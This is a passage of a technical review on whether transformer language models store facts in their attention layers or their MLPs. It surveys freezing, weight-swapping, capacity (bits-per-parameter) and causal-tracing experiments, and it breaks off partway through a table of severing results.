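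In a model with many layers, an MLP at the position of "France" has direct access to that word. But the model predicts "Paris" at a later position, so the error signal must travel back through attention, and it is also weak until attention has learned to focus on "France". Chen and colleagues suggest extending their definition to include information that earlier layers have already moved to the last position. An MLP that receives a clear copy of both "France" and "capital" could then learn to predict "Paris" as quickly as it learns "to" → "the", but their theorem doesn't cover this case.

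Even if attention and the MLP are each large enough to hold every fact, their learning speeds could affect where the facts end up. Once one of them gives the right answer with high probability, the remaining error is small, so the other has little left to learn from. To predict where the facts go, a theory would therefore have to compare how quickly a trainable value-output matrix and a trainable MLP learn the same subject-relation pairs while attention is still learning to find the right tokens. Vural and colleagues analyse how attention learns to find the right token, but not this competition between attention and the MLP. Chen and colleagues analyse the competition for associations that require no search.

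## Experiments that freeze or swap the attention or the MLP of a small model

Experiments on small models can help show where facts are stored, even without a theory that predicts it. One method is to freeze part of the model at its random initial values, so that training has to store the facts elsewhere. Another is to replace part of a trained model with one that holds different facts, much as Ravfogel and colleagues did with the subject embeddings.

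### Training with one part frozen

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained two-layer transformers to memorise 512² (262,144) random associations. Each association had one of 512 possible answers, so each answer takes nine bits and the whole set about 2.36 million. The models had embeddings for only one or two thousand tokens, so each input must have had at least two tokens, like a subject and a relation.

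They compared a standard model with three others:

- **Frozen MLP.** The MLP weights keep their random starting values.
- **Frozen query-key.** The query and key matrices keep their random starting values, and everything else is trainable.
- **Random attention.** A fixed table of random numbers replaces the attention weights, so each position receives the same mixture of positions for every prompt.

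All four had the same embedding dimension and trained for 10,000 steps. The last column of the table is the accuracy times 2.36 million bits, divided by the number of trainable weights.

| Model | Trainable weights | Accuracy | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |
| Frozen query-key | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| Random attention | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |

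(One sentence in the paper swaps the bits per weight of the frozen-MLP and frozen query-key models, but the accuracies and weight counts confirm the values given here.)

Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the memorising and that attention works with them. Accuracy dropped to 19 per cent, but about half of the trainable weights disappeared along with the MLPs. If the remaining weights had stored 2.98 bits each, accuracy would still have fallen to 50 per cent. The smaller number of weights can therefore explain roughly 50 of the 81 lost points, and poorer use of the remaining weights can explain the other 31.

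The 19 per cent doesn't measure what attention can store either. The weight counts imply an embedding dimension of 128, so about two thirds of the frozen-MLP model's trainable weights are in its input and output embeddings, and only about 66,000 are in the value and output matrices. To hold 19 per cent of the answers by themselves, those matrices would have needed almost seven bits per weight, more than twice the standard model's average, so the embeddings or the query-key matrices probably helped.

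Freezing the query and key matrices removed only 66,048 trainable weights but lost 31 per cent of the answers, or about 11 bits per frozen weight. Freezing the MLPs lost about five bits per frozen weight. Both figures are well above the standard model's 2.98 bits per weight, so neither measures how much information the frozen part had stored. A trainable part evidently also helps the other weights store more. The proof by Dana and colleagues suggests that the query-key matrices do this by making the attention weights depend on the particular pair of tokens, which gives the later weights inputs that are easier to tell apart.

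A larger gap for the question of where facts are stored is that Dong and colleagues did not include the direct counterpart to the frozen-MLP model, which would have frozen value and output matrices and trainable MLPs. Freezing the query-key matrices leaves the value and output matrices trainable, and the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues stores its facts in those matrices. They are also trainable in the random-attention model. Its result of 67 per cent shows that a model can memorise without learning where to attend, but some of the answers could still be stored in its attention layers.

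Learned attention patterns also matter less when a model has more weights. In a separate search over larger models, with embedding dimensions of 512 and 1,024, both the frozen query-key model and the random-attention model memorised all the associations. This is not very surprising, because the task requires almost no searching by attention. The random-attention model's 384 extra weights for position vectors cover only three positions.

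Results were very different when the answer was in the prompt. In a retrieval task, the model saw up to 30 random pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and had to return the second. The frozen-MLP model got every answer right and the frozen query-key model got 97 per cent right, but the random-attention model got only 11 per cent. Looking something up in the prompt therefore required attention that responds to the prompt, but not trainable MLPs. A recall task with many noise tokens also requires this kind of lookup, since the model has to find "France" and "capital" in the prompt before it can use anything stored in its weights.

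### An old MLP beside new attention

A frozen part can't store anything, so freezing can't show how the parts divide the facts when all of them are trainable. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Alex Nguyen, Kenneth Norman and Gautam Reddy trained complete models and recombined weights from two points in training.

The models had one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. The researchers trained them on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others, to predict each bit from the bits before it. After 40,000 steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000 steps. By then the models had forgotten the first set.

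They then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance (50 per cent for a single bit). Its attention weights came from a model that could no longer recall these sequences, so the old MLP weights must have supplied the missing information.

The paper reports only that the hybrid's accuracy was above chance. This shows that the MLP held something about the old sequences, but not that it held nearly all of them. Incomplete recovery would also be hard to interpret, because the attention weights had changed over 40,000 steps. The old MLP therefore received its inputs in a form it had not been trained on, and it could have failed to return sequences that were still in its weights.

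Nguyen and colleagues do not report the reverse swap, with the old attention weights and the new MLP. If that hybrid also recalled some of the first set, both parts would have to have stored it. Without this test, the experiment can't rule out storage in attention.

Two further experiments suggest that attention had mostly learned something reusable. In the first, the researchers gave the model 1,000 new sequences and trained a linear classifier to identify each one from the model's internal vectors. The classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time when it used the attention outputs, even early in the model's training. Its accuracy with the MLP outputs stayed well below 50 per cent and fell as the model's training went on. The attention outputs carried the identity of the input sequence, and the MLP turned this into a prediction of the next bit.

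In the second experiment, the researchers copied the model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new sequences for up to 1,000 steps. Copies made later in training learned the new sequences better, as did copies of larger models. An MLP can therefore store new data even when the attention weights were learned from entirely different data. When the researchers kept the attention weights at zero throughout, the models learned almost nothing.

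The setup uses only two tokens, 0 and 1, so the token embeddings are too small to store 100,000 sequences. This also avoids one ambiguity in the work of Dong and colleagues.

Random sequences differ from subject-relation facts in ways that favour the MLP, though. Every prediction has only two possible answers, which is the worst case for a linear memory, so the value-output matrices would store these data poorly. Attention also has to combine many positions, because it takes about 17 bits to tell one sequence from 99,999 others. This is harder than a recall task, where two tokens are enough to identify (France, capital).

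### Inserting an MLP that already holds the facts

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built an MLP that stores a random set of facts, froze it, inserted it into a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the model. The prompts again had one token that stood for both the subject and the relation, this time with 8 to 16 filler tokens on either side.

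To check that attention had not simply learned the same facts for itself, the researchers measured what they call fact-adaptive accuracy:

1. Train the transformer around an MLP that stores fact set A.
2. Replace that MLP with another one that stores a different fact set, B.
3. Without any more training, measure the accuracy on fact set B.

Suppose France goes with Paris in set A and with Lyon in set B. If attention only finds "France" and passes it on, the model will answer "Lyon" after the MLP swap. If the attention weights have learned to output "Paris", they will still push the model towards that answer. A score near 100 per cent therefore means that the rest of the model can retrieve whatever facts the MLP contains.

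The researchers had to change the architecture to get such scores. Besides fixing the value and output matrices, they removed the residual connections (which let information bypass a layer), gave the transformer and the MLP the same embeddings, and froze the step that rescales the MLP's input. In the follow-up paper, Garcia and colleagues list two changes as necessary: removing the residual connection after attention and fixing the value and output matrices.

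These changes limit what the result can show about ordinary transformers. The researchers had to rule out storage in the value and output matrices, which suggests that a standard layer would have stored some of the facts there.

### Why noisy attention requires a margin

An MLP inside a transformer needs some spare margin because it receives an imperfect copy of the vector for a word such as "France" from attention. Garcia and colleagues define the attention noise ceiling as the largest distance, over all facts and prompts, between the vector that attention passes on and the exact vector.

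How much noise an MLP can tolerate depends on how steep it is. Suppose that moving the input by a distance ε moves the output by at most Lε, where L is called the Lipschitz constant. The margin depends on the difference between the right answer's vector and a wrong one's, which has a length of about √2 for unrelated vectors of length 1. The noise can therefore reduce the margin by at most

√2 L ε.

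If L is 3 and the vector from attention is off by up to 0.05, the margin can fall by about 0.21. An MLP whose smallest margin is 0.25 will still return the right answer for every fact. An MLP whose smallest margin is 0.1 also stores every fact when tested by itself, but it may return wrong answers in the transformer.

Garcia and colleagues trained one MLP to rank the right answer first and another of the same size to reproduce the answer's whole vector. The first MLP was perfect on its own, but a transformer built around it reached only about 90 per cent accuracy. A transformer built around the second was almost perfect.

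There can also be a tradeoff between capacity and tolerance to noise. Dugan and colleagues took embeddings that were crowded together and spread them apart to different degrees, a procedure called whitening, before training an MLP. With more whitening, the MLP could store more facts, but the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of them. The MLP's Lipschitz constant, a measure of its steepness, predicted this share well, and the share was smaller for steeper MLPs.

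Dugan and colleagues suspect that this kind of failure happens because a steep MLP makes it harder for gradient descent to train the attention layer around it, while Garcia and colleagues attribute it to errors in the input. Both explanations could well be true, since a steep MLP amplifies errors in its input and also makes the training signal for attention less stable.

### How much the surrounding attention adds

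Garcia and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy, on the same facts the transformer had trained on. By this measure, a transformer with an MLP of a given size could learn roughly two to eight times as many facts as it could by fact-adaptive accuracy. They take this as a sign that the attention layer helped store the facts.

Under the ordinary measure, the weakest MLP designs closed much of their gap to the better ones, as we would expect if attention makes up for facts that the MLP can't return.

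Even so, the factor of two to eight does not measure attention's share, because the two counts used different thresholds, 99 per cent for ordinary accuracy and 100 per cent for fact-adaptive accuracy. The 99 per cent threshold lets a model miss the facts with the smallest margins.

The attention layer is also too small to explain a large factor at every MLP size. It had a single head and an embedding dimension of 128 in all runs, while the MLPs had between 44 and 1,408 hidden units. By Barnfield and colleagues' limit, a 128 by 128 matrix holds around 1,200 facts. A fully trainable value-output matrix might therefore help the narrowest MLP noticeably but would add very little to the widest.

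Attention could also help by learning during training to pass on "France" in a slightly altered form that happens to raise a small margin in this particular MLP. Such corrections depend on the fact set and become useless when the MLP is swapped, so fact-adaptive accuracy would not count them. The attention weights would contain information about the facts but would not store the answers, because they could not produce "Paris" from "France".

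### Changing facts by exchanging the MLP

If an MLP is the only store, replacing it should change the facts and nothing else. Garcia and colleagues tested this with sentences about books and their authors. Their one-layer transformer learned 16,384 facts, each phrased 16 ways, with a frozen MLP that stored the authors. A small trainable component beside the MLP handled the wording.

To edit the model, the researchers changed the listed author for 10 per cent of the books, trained a new MLP on the complete revised list and put it in place of the old one. The score combined accuracy on the changed facts, on new phrasings of those facts, and on the facts that should have stayed the same. Replacing the MLP scored 0.999 out of 1, while AlphaEdit, the best of three methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.550. The model's perplexity on the other words, a measure of how uncertain its predictions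 are, rose by only about 2 per cent.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is somewhat unequal, because swapping the MLP requires the full list of facts and a model built so that one known component stores them all. Neither is available for a pretrained language model.

The changed facts test whether attention also stores the authors. If attention had kept the old authors, they would have competed with the new ones, yet the model named the new author 99.8 per cent of the time. The unchanged 90 per cent of facts can't test this, because attention and the new MLP would hold the same authors for them. Dugan and colleagues ran a stricter version, in which the new MLP assigned a different author to every book, and the model gave the new authors with over 99 per cent accuracy.

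### An earlier test with frozen attention in Pythia

An earlier experiment froze attention while a model pretrained on real text memorised new passages. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with new passages mixed into the original data. They found that a model could still memorise passages word for word when its attention heads were frozen, using only the attention patterns it had learned from ordinary text. This agrees with the results from the copied models of Nguyen and colleagues, in which an MLP learned new sequences while the attention was frozen.

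When all the weights were trainable, however, the memorised text was not stored only in the MLPs. Huang and colleagues compared a 160-million-parameter model that had seen the new passages with a control model trained on the same data without them. They copied internal vectors from the first model into the control while it processed the start of a memorised passage. If copying a layer's input made the control produce the next memorised token, the control's own weights in that layer were sufficient. If only copying the layer's output worked, the first model's weights in that layer must have contributed something.

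In most attention and MLP layers, copying the input was more than half as effective as copying the output. It was only around 30 per cent as effective in two MLP layers and two attention layers, all near the start of the model. Huang and colleagues think these four layers probably store memorised information. Attention thus seems to have contributed to memorising when it was available, although it was not necessary.

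Memorising a passage is also a less strict test than recalling a random fact. The control model predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly because they were easy to guess from the rest of the text.

### What each design can prove

Freezing is mainly a test of what the trainable parts can do by themselves, and swapping is a test of what a particular set of trained weights contains. In both cases a success is more informative than a failure:

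| Result | What follows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns the facts with one part frozen | Training doesn't need that part to store them | The part stores some facts when it is trainable |
| A model fails to learn them with one part frozen | The other parts could not learn them in that training run | The part only helped the others, or too few weights were left |
| A transplanted part restores the old facts | Its weights held information about them | The part it was separated from held some as well |
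| A transplanted part restores nothing | Very little | It held facts that its new surroundings could not read out |

Nichani and colleagues' recall task would allow a much stricter test than any of these. Its embeddings are random and fixed, so they can't hold the facts, and its answers are varied enough for a value-output matrix to store them. One could train a layer on one set of facts and then on another, with every attention and MLP weight trainable, then restore the old MLP and the old value-output matrices in turn. The query-key matrices should not be swapped, because replacing them could destroy recall even if they held none of the answers.

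## Language models trained on invented biographies, with and without MLPs

Most of the small models so far had one or two layers and single-token subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used models closer to real language models in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-2 with up to 28 layers on English biographies of invented people and measured how much each model had learned. Some of these models had no MLPs.

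### From a biography to bits

One of the invented people is Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li drew these details at random from fixed lists, except for the city of work, which is determined by the employer. Each detail can be written as any of 50 sentences, and each new biography of Anya selects the sentences again and puts them in a new order.

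Because the details are random, a model can't guess one from another, and the length of each list determines how many bits the detail contains:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With 100,000 people, one in 1,600 possible names occurs, which adds log₂ 1,600 ≈ 10.6 bits per person. This brings the total to 58.2 bits for Anya and about 5.8 million bits for the whole dataset.

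A model that has learned only some of Anya's details gets partial credit. If it gives probability p to the correct combination of details, it gets 47.6 + log₂ p bits. For example, a model that has learned everything except her employer, and gives each of the 263 possible employers equal probability, gets 39.6 bits. Ordinary words such as "was born on" don't count toward the total. By the earlier counting argument, the model's weights must contain at least as many bits as the total credit. Dividing that total by the number of parameters gives the model's bits per parameter.

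### Two bits per parameter

In Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiment, each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different wordings. Their models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the datasets had between 10,000 and 10 million people. The best models for each dataset stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3.

For 10 million people, the total is about 516 million bits. The model Allen-Zhu and Li trained on them had 20 layers, an embedding dimension of 1,024 and about 255 million parameters. Depth and width made little difference, although models with a single layer, like most of the toy models, stored slightly less. The ratio was also about 2 bits per parameter when a language model wrote the biographies, and when random ID numbers replaced the personal details.

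Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of the facts they had stored, so they had not just memorised sentences. Only models filled to capacity lost some accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li report this check for standard GPT-2 models, which leaves open whether models without MLPs can use their facts as flexibly.

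### Removing the MLPs

A GPT-2 layer usually has 4d² attention weights and 8d² MLP weights. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one variant with the MLP cut to a quarter of its size (2d² weights) and another with no MLP. After 1,000 exposures, both still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. They conclude that attention layers can also store knowledge.

Removing the MLPs still reduces how much a model can store, because it removes parameters. With 12 layers and d = 768, GPT-2 has about 87 million parameters in this experiment and, at 2 bits each, can store about 175 million bits. Without MLPs it has 31 million parameters and can store about 62 million bits, roughly a third as much. To store the same facts as the standard model, an attention-only model needs more or wider layers, enough to give it about the same number of parameters.

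The embeddings might also hold some of the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li count embeddings only for the 3,275 tokens that occur in the biographies, which is about 2.5 million numbers at d = 768. To store all 62 million bits, each number would have to hold about 25 bits. Even if each held 4 bits, the attention weights would still have to store 1.8 bits each. Embeddings therefore can't explain the result in models of this size. They could explain much of it in the smallest models, because a two-layer model with d = 128 and no MLPs has about three quarters of its parameters in the embeddings.

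Trained attention also needs far fewer weights here than the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues. With up to 300 answers per relation, that construction would need about 300 weights per person, even without its logarithmic factors. At 2 bits per parameter, trained attention needs fewer than 30. Several layers of attention can do things that one layer cannot. For example, an early layer can combine the tokens of a name into one vector, which can then influence where later heads attend.

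The experiment doesn't show which attention weights hold the facts. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), a study of single attention layers without MLPs, found that capacity depends more on the size of the value-output matrices than on the size of the query-key matrices.

### After 100 exposures

The architecture matters much more when each fact appears only 100 times. Standard GPT-2 then stores about 1 bit per parameter, and some of the variants store less:

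| Model | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | about 2 bits per parameter | about 1 bit per parameter |
| GPT-2 with quarter-size MLPs | about the same | about the same |
| GPT-2 without MLPs | about the same | lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |
| Llama and Mistral architectures | about the same, except in very small models | lower by a factor of about 1.3 |

Llama and Mistral use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two different projections of the input. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced Llama's gated MLP with a standard one, most of Llama's disadvantage disappeared. They tried three learning rates for the models that did worse and reported the best result, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the disadvantage.

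The pattern suggests that attention and MLP layers differ more in how quickly they learn than in how much they can eventually store. A model without MLPs is well behind after 100 exposures but has caught up by 1,000. Allen-Zhu (2025), a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, gives the same interpretation and compares architectures at 100 exposures because longer training hides the differences.

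The later work also supports this interpretation. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. These layers add less than half a per cent to the parameters of a small GPT-2, so they can store very little, yet they recovered about half of the capacity that gated MLPs had lost. Similarly, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* found that gated and ordinary MLPs need almost the same number of parameters to supply a transformer with a given set of facts.

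The quarter-size MLP results suggest that MLPs do more than add fast-learning weights. Shrinking the MLPs reduces their share of a layer's weights from two thirds to one third, but the loss of their advantage was negligible. About half of it should have disappeared if it came only from those weights. A small MLP may therefore help the attention weights learn, much as the trainable parts seemed to help each other in Dong and colleagues' freezing experiments.

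### A later test at equal size

Nobody seems to have published a study that repeats the MLP removal on the biographies. In the closest later test, *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 105 billion tokens of synthetic text that included many reasoning exercises, and measured how well the models predicted the next token.

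The attention-only model had 20 layers and 24 million parameters. Its loss was 0.47 nats higher than that of a standard model with the same depth and 87 million parameters, so it gave the right token about 1.6 times less probability on average. Its loss was only about 0.0055 nats higher than that of a four-layer standard model with the same number of parameters, a difference of roughly half a per cent in probability. The 0.0055 figure comes from two pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the attention-only model did better, but the standard model had become unstable near the end of training.

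The gap at equal size also shrank with training, as it did for the biographies, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. But the attention-only model needed about twice as much computation per token, and a standard model given the same training computation was ahead by 0.26 nats.

Ndubuaku and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to weaker recall from the weights. They had expected the gap to be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, but by the end of training the attention-only model was slightly ahead on these. It was behind only on the text of the questions, where earlier words do little to help predict the next one. They then predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web pages and measured 0.040. This supports their revised account, but predicting the next word of a question or a web page is not the same as recalling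 a fact, and they did not count facts the way Allen-Zhu and Li did.

Ndubuaku and colleagues also tracked the stable rank of each weight matrix, roughly the number of directions in which it acts strongly. In standard models, the MLP's second matrix kept gaining rank for most of the training. In attention-only models, the attention output matrix kept gaining rank instead, while the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. The researchers interpret this as storage moving to attention when there is no MLP. However, rank alone can't show what a matrix stores, and the models had at most 87 million parameters.

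### Why other studies find different ratios

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so two bits is not a fixed limit for transformers. They used random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each sequence 704. They measured memorisation as the total bits in the data minus the bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. They took the largest amount a model memorised from any dataset as its capacity.

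Morris and colleagues count every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and details, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. This probably explains little of the difference, because the ratio was also about 2 for the ID numbers, where the surrounding text was very simple. Varied wording doesn't explain it either, since the models stored slightly less when each person had only one fixed biography.

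Training time may matter more. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps with batches of 2,048. One model, with 6.9 million parameters, could store about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. If each batch held 2,048 sequences, each sequence in a dataset of that size would have appeared more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. This explanation is uncertain, because Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their ratio much. Numerical precision had only a small effect in Morris and colleagues' models. Doubling the number of bits in each weight raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

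Other setups give far fewer bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* estimates 0.5 to 1 for random binary sequences, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 for random labels. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing architectures on the same data with the same training, as Allen-Zhu and Li did when they removed the MLPs.

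### Whether attention stores facts when there is an MLP

A model without MLPs must store most of its facts in its attention layers, so it shows only that attention can store them when there are no MLPs. Allen-Zhu and Li go further and think it unlikely that MLPs alone store the knowledge in a standard model, since attention layers are of comparable size and can store it too.

The ratio of 2 bits per parameter doesn't show whether standard GPT-2 stores facts in its attention or MLP layers. Leaving the embeddings aside, a layer of width d has 12d² weights, which store 24d² bits at that ratio. If all of these bits were in the MLP, its 8d² weights would have to hold 3 bits each. Morris and colleagues measured more than 3 bits per parameter on average across whole models, so a standard model could store 2 bits per parameter with every fact in its MLPs.

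The model with the quarter-size MLP is better evidence. Each of its layers has 6d² weights and stores 12d² bits, so the 2d² weights in the MLP would need to hold 6 bits each to store everything. If they held 4 bits each, slightly more than the average that Morris and colleagues found, the attention weights would still have to store about 1 bit each. But 4 bits is not a proven limit. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding every weight of a standard model to 8 bits did no harm, while rounding to 4 bits reduced the ratio to 0.7, so a weight might be able to hold 6 bits. Still, attention probably stores some of the facts in this model, even though it has an MLP.

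Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the last layer from models that were storing nearly as much knowledge as they could hold. The models lost much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, and Allen-Zhu and Li compare this kind of storage to a safe with a combination lock. Since removing a layer removes both attention and an MLP, this test can't show which of them held the missing facts.

A model with capacity to spare could still put most of its facts in the MLPs, if they learn faster than attention does.

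## Blocking and restoring attention and MLP outputs in pretrained models

Retraining a large language model with one part frozen or missing is expensive, so most researchers who study pretrained models keep the weights fixed. They change some activations while the model answers a prompt and measure the effect on the answer.

### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes this one with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

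1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save every vector it computes and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
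3. **Restored run.** They add the noise again, but at one position and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the corrupted run to the restored run. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, which left about 18.6 percentage points to recover.

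Restoring a single vector had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, as expected because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle" in this example), where restoring the running vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

To separate the effects of attention and MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring it around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5 per cent, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

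Some subjects differ from these averages. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the vector at "Mitsubishi" was decisive rather than the one at "Electric", and for "Windows Media Player" it was the one at "Windows". In both cases the first word already provides most of the information the model needs.

### Severing the MLPs

Restoring an MLP output might bring back "Seattle" even if the MLP's computation was unimportant. Meng and colleagues therefore also tested whether that computation was needed. They restored the running vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. The clean vector could still pass up through the layers and attention could still read it, but it could no longer affect the MLP outputs at that position.

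Severing the MLPs removed most of the effect of restoring vectors in the lowest layers but changed little for vectors restored in higher layers. A clean vector in a low layer evidently identifies the Space Needle, but the model needs MLPs in the middle layers to turn it into something later layers can use. Severing attention instead did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

Meng and colleagues concluded from these results that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject. The severing test supports the claim that MLPs make necessary changes to the subject's vector, but it doesn't show whether those changes retrieve a fact or prepare the vector for a later layer that retrieves it.

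### How much depends on the noise

The size of the MLP effect depends heavily on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored.

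Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces vectors unlike any that occurred in training, so some parts of the model stop working normally. In a different task, they found that noise largely disabled an attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small that normally detects repeated names. In some arithmetic tasks, however, swapping gave the sharper peaks, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates peaks.

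The two methods also remove different information. Noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark. Swapping it for the Colosseum hides only what distinguishes the two, so the effect of restoring an MLP output excludes information they share. The figures of 6.6 and 1.6 points therefore apply only to one way of corrupting the prompt, and they don't show that MLPs hold four times as many facts as attention.

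### Recall in three steps

Geva and colleagues asked how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts it already got right, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

The attention knockout experiments stopped the last position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent. This second effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

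Part of the 60 per cent arises because these models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues did not block attention to the first token, blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability by up to 40 per cent. The order of the two steps stayed the same.

They then applied the unembedding to the vector at the last subject token at each layer and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so applying the unembedding to these models' embeddings recovers little of this information.

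One experiment tested where the related words came from by setting either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the share of related words in GPT-2 by about 88 per cent, while removing the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

This is good evidence that MLPs enrich the subject's vector, but related words are a loose measure of stored facts. For Joe Montana, the highest-scoring words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback", which would fit many other players. Keeping or losing most of these words therefore doesn't establish whether a model can name the team Montana played for.

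Finally, Geva and colleagues looked at what each layer adds to the last position. In 68.2 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer, read by itself, had the model's answer as its top token. The same was true of at least one MLP layer in only 31.3 per cent. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was doing more than copying that vector's top word. Attention also depended on the enriched vector, and produced the answer up to 50 per cent less often when the researchers gave it the subject's vector from an early layer instead.

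Their account of recall therefore has three steps:

1. Early MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the answer from the subject's vector.

The third step may use facts stored in attention itself. For every case in which attention produced the answer, Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the ten strongest links from one of the subject's tokens in any head's value-output matrix. They found such a head in 30.2 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. In GPT-2, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head linked "iPod" to "Apple".

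Some of these links are too general to count as facts about the subject. For Philippus van Limborch, a head linked "van" to "Amsterdam", but also to "Dutch" and "Netherlands". Such a head would help with many Dutch names but could not be used to distinguish one person from another. The check also used plain token embeddings, whereas heads in the upper layers receive vectors that dozens of earlier layers have changed. The check shows that attention weights contain associations that match some answers, but not how often the model uses them.

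### The Qwen exception

Both sets of experiments used GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were distilled, meaning they were Qwen or Llama models trained further to imitate a larger DeepSeek model. The researchers sampled 100 facts that the models predicted correctly, a small number for comparing so many models.

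In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had large effects, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, the large effects came from restoring early attention outputs instead. In the larger Qwen models, early attention and early MLPs both contributed.

Choe and colleagues then set the attention or MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token. They measured the share of the model's top 50 tokens that were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, a looser version of Geva and colleagues' measure. Blocking early attention sharply reduced this share in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart, whereas blocking early MLPs sharply reduced it in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models store a substantial part of their factual associations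 in early attention layers.

Their own severing test points the other way. For each model, they severed the attention or MLP layers in which the restoration effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

| Model | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
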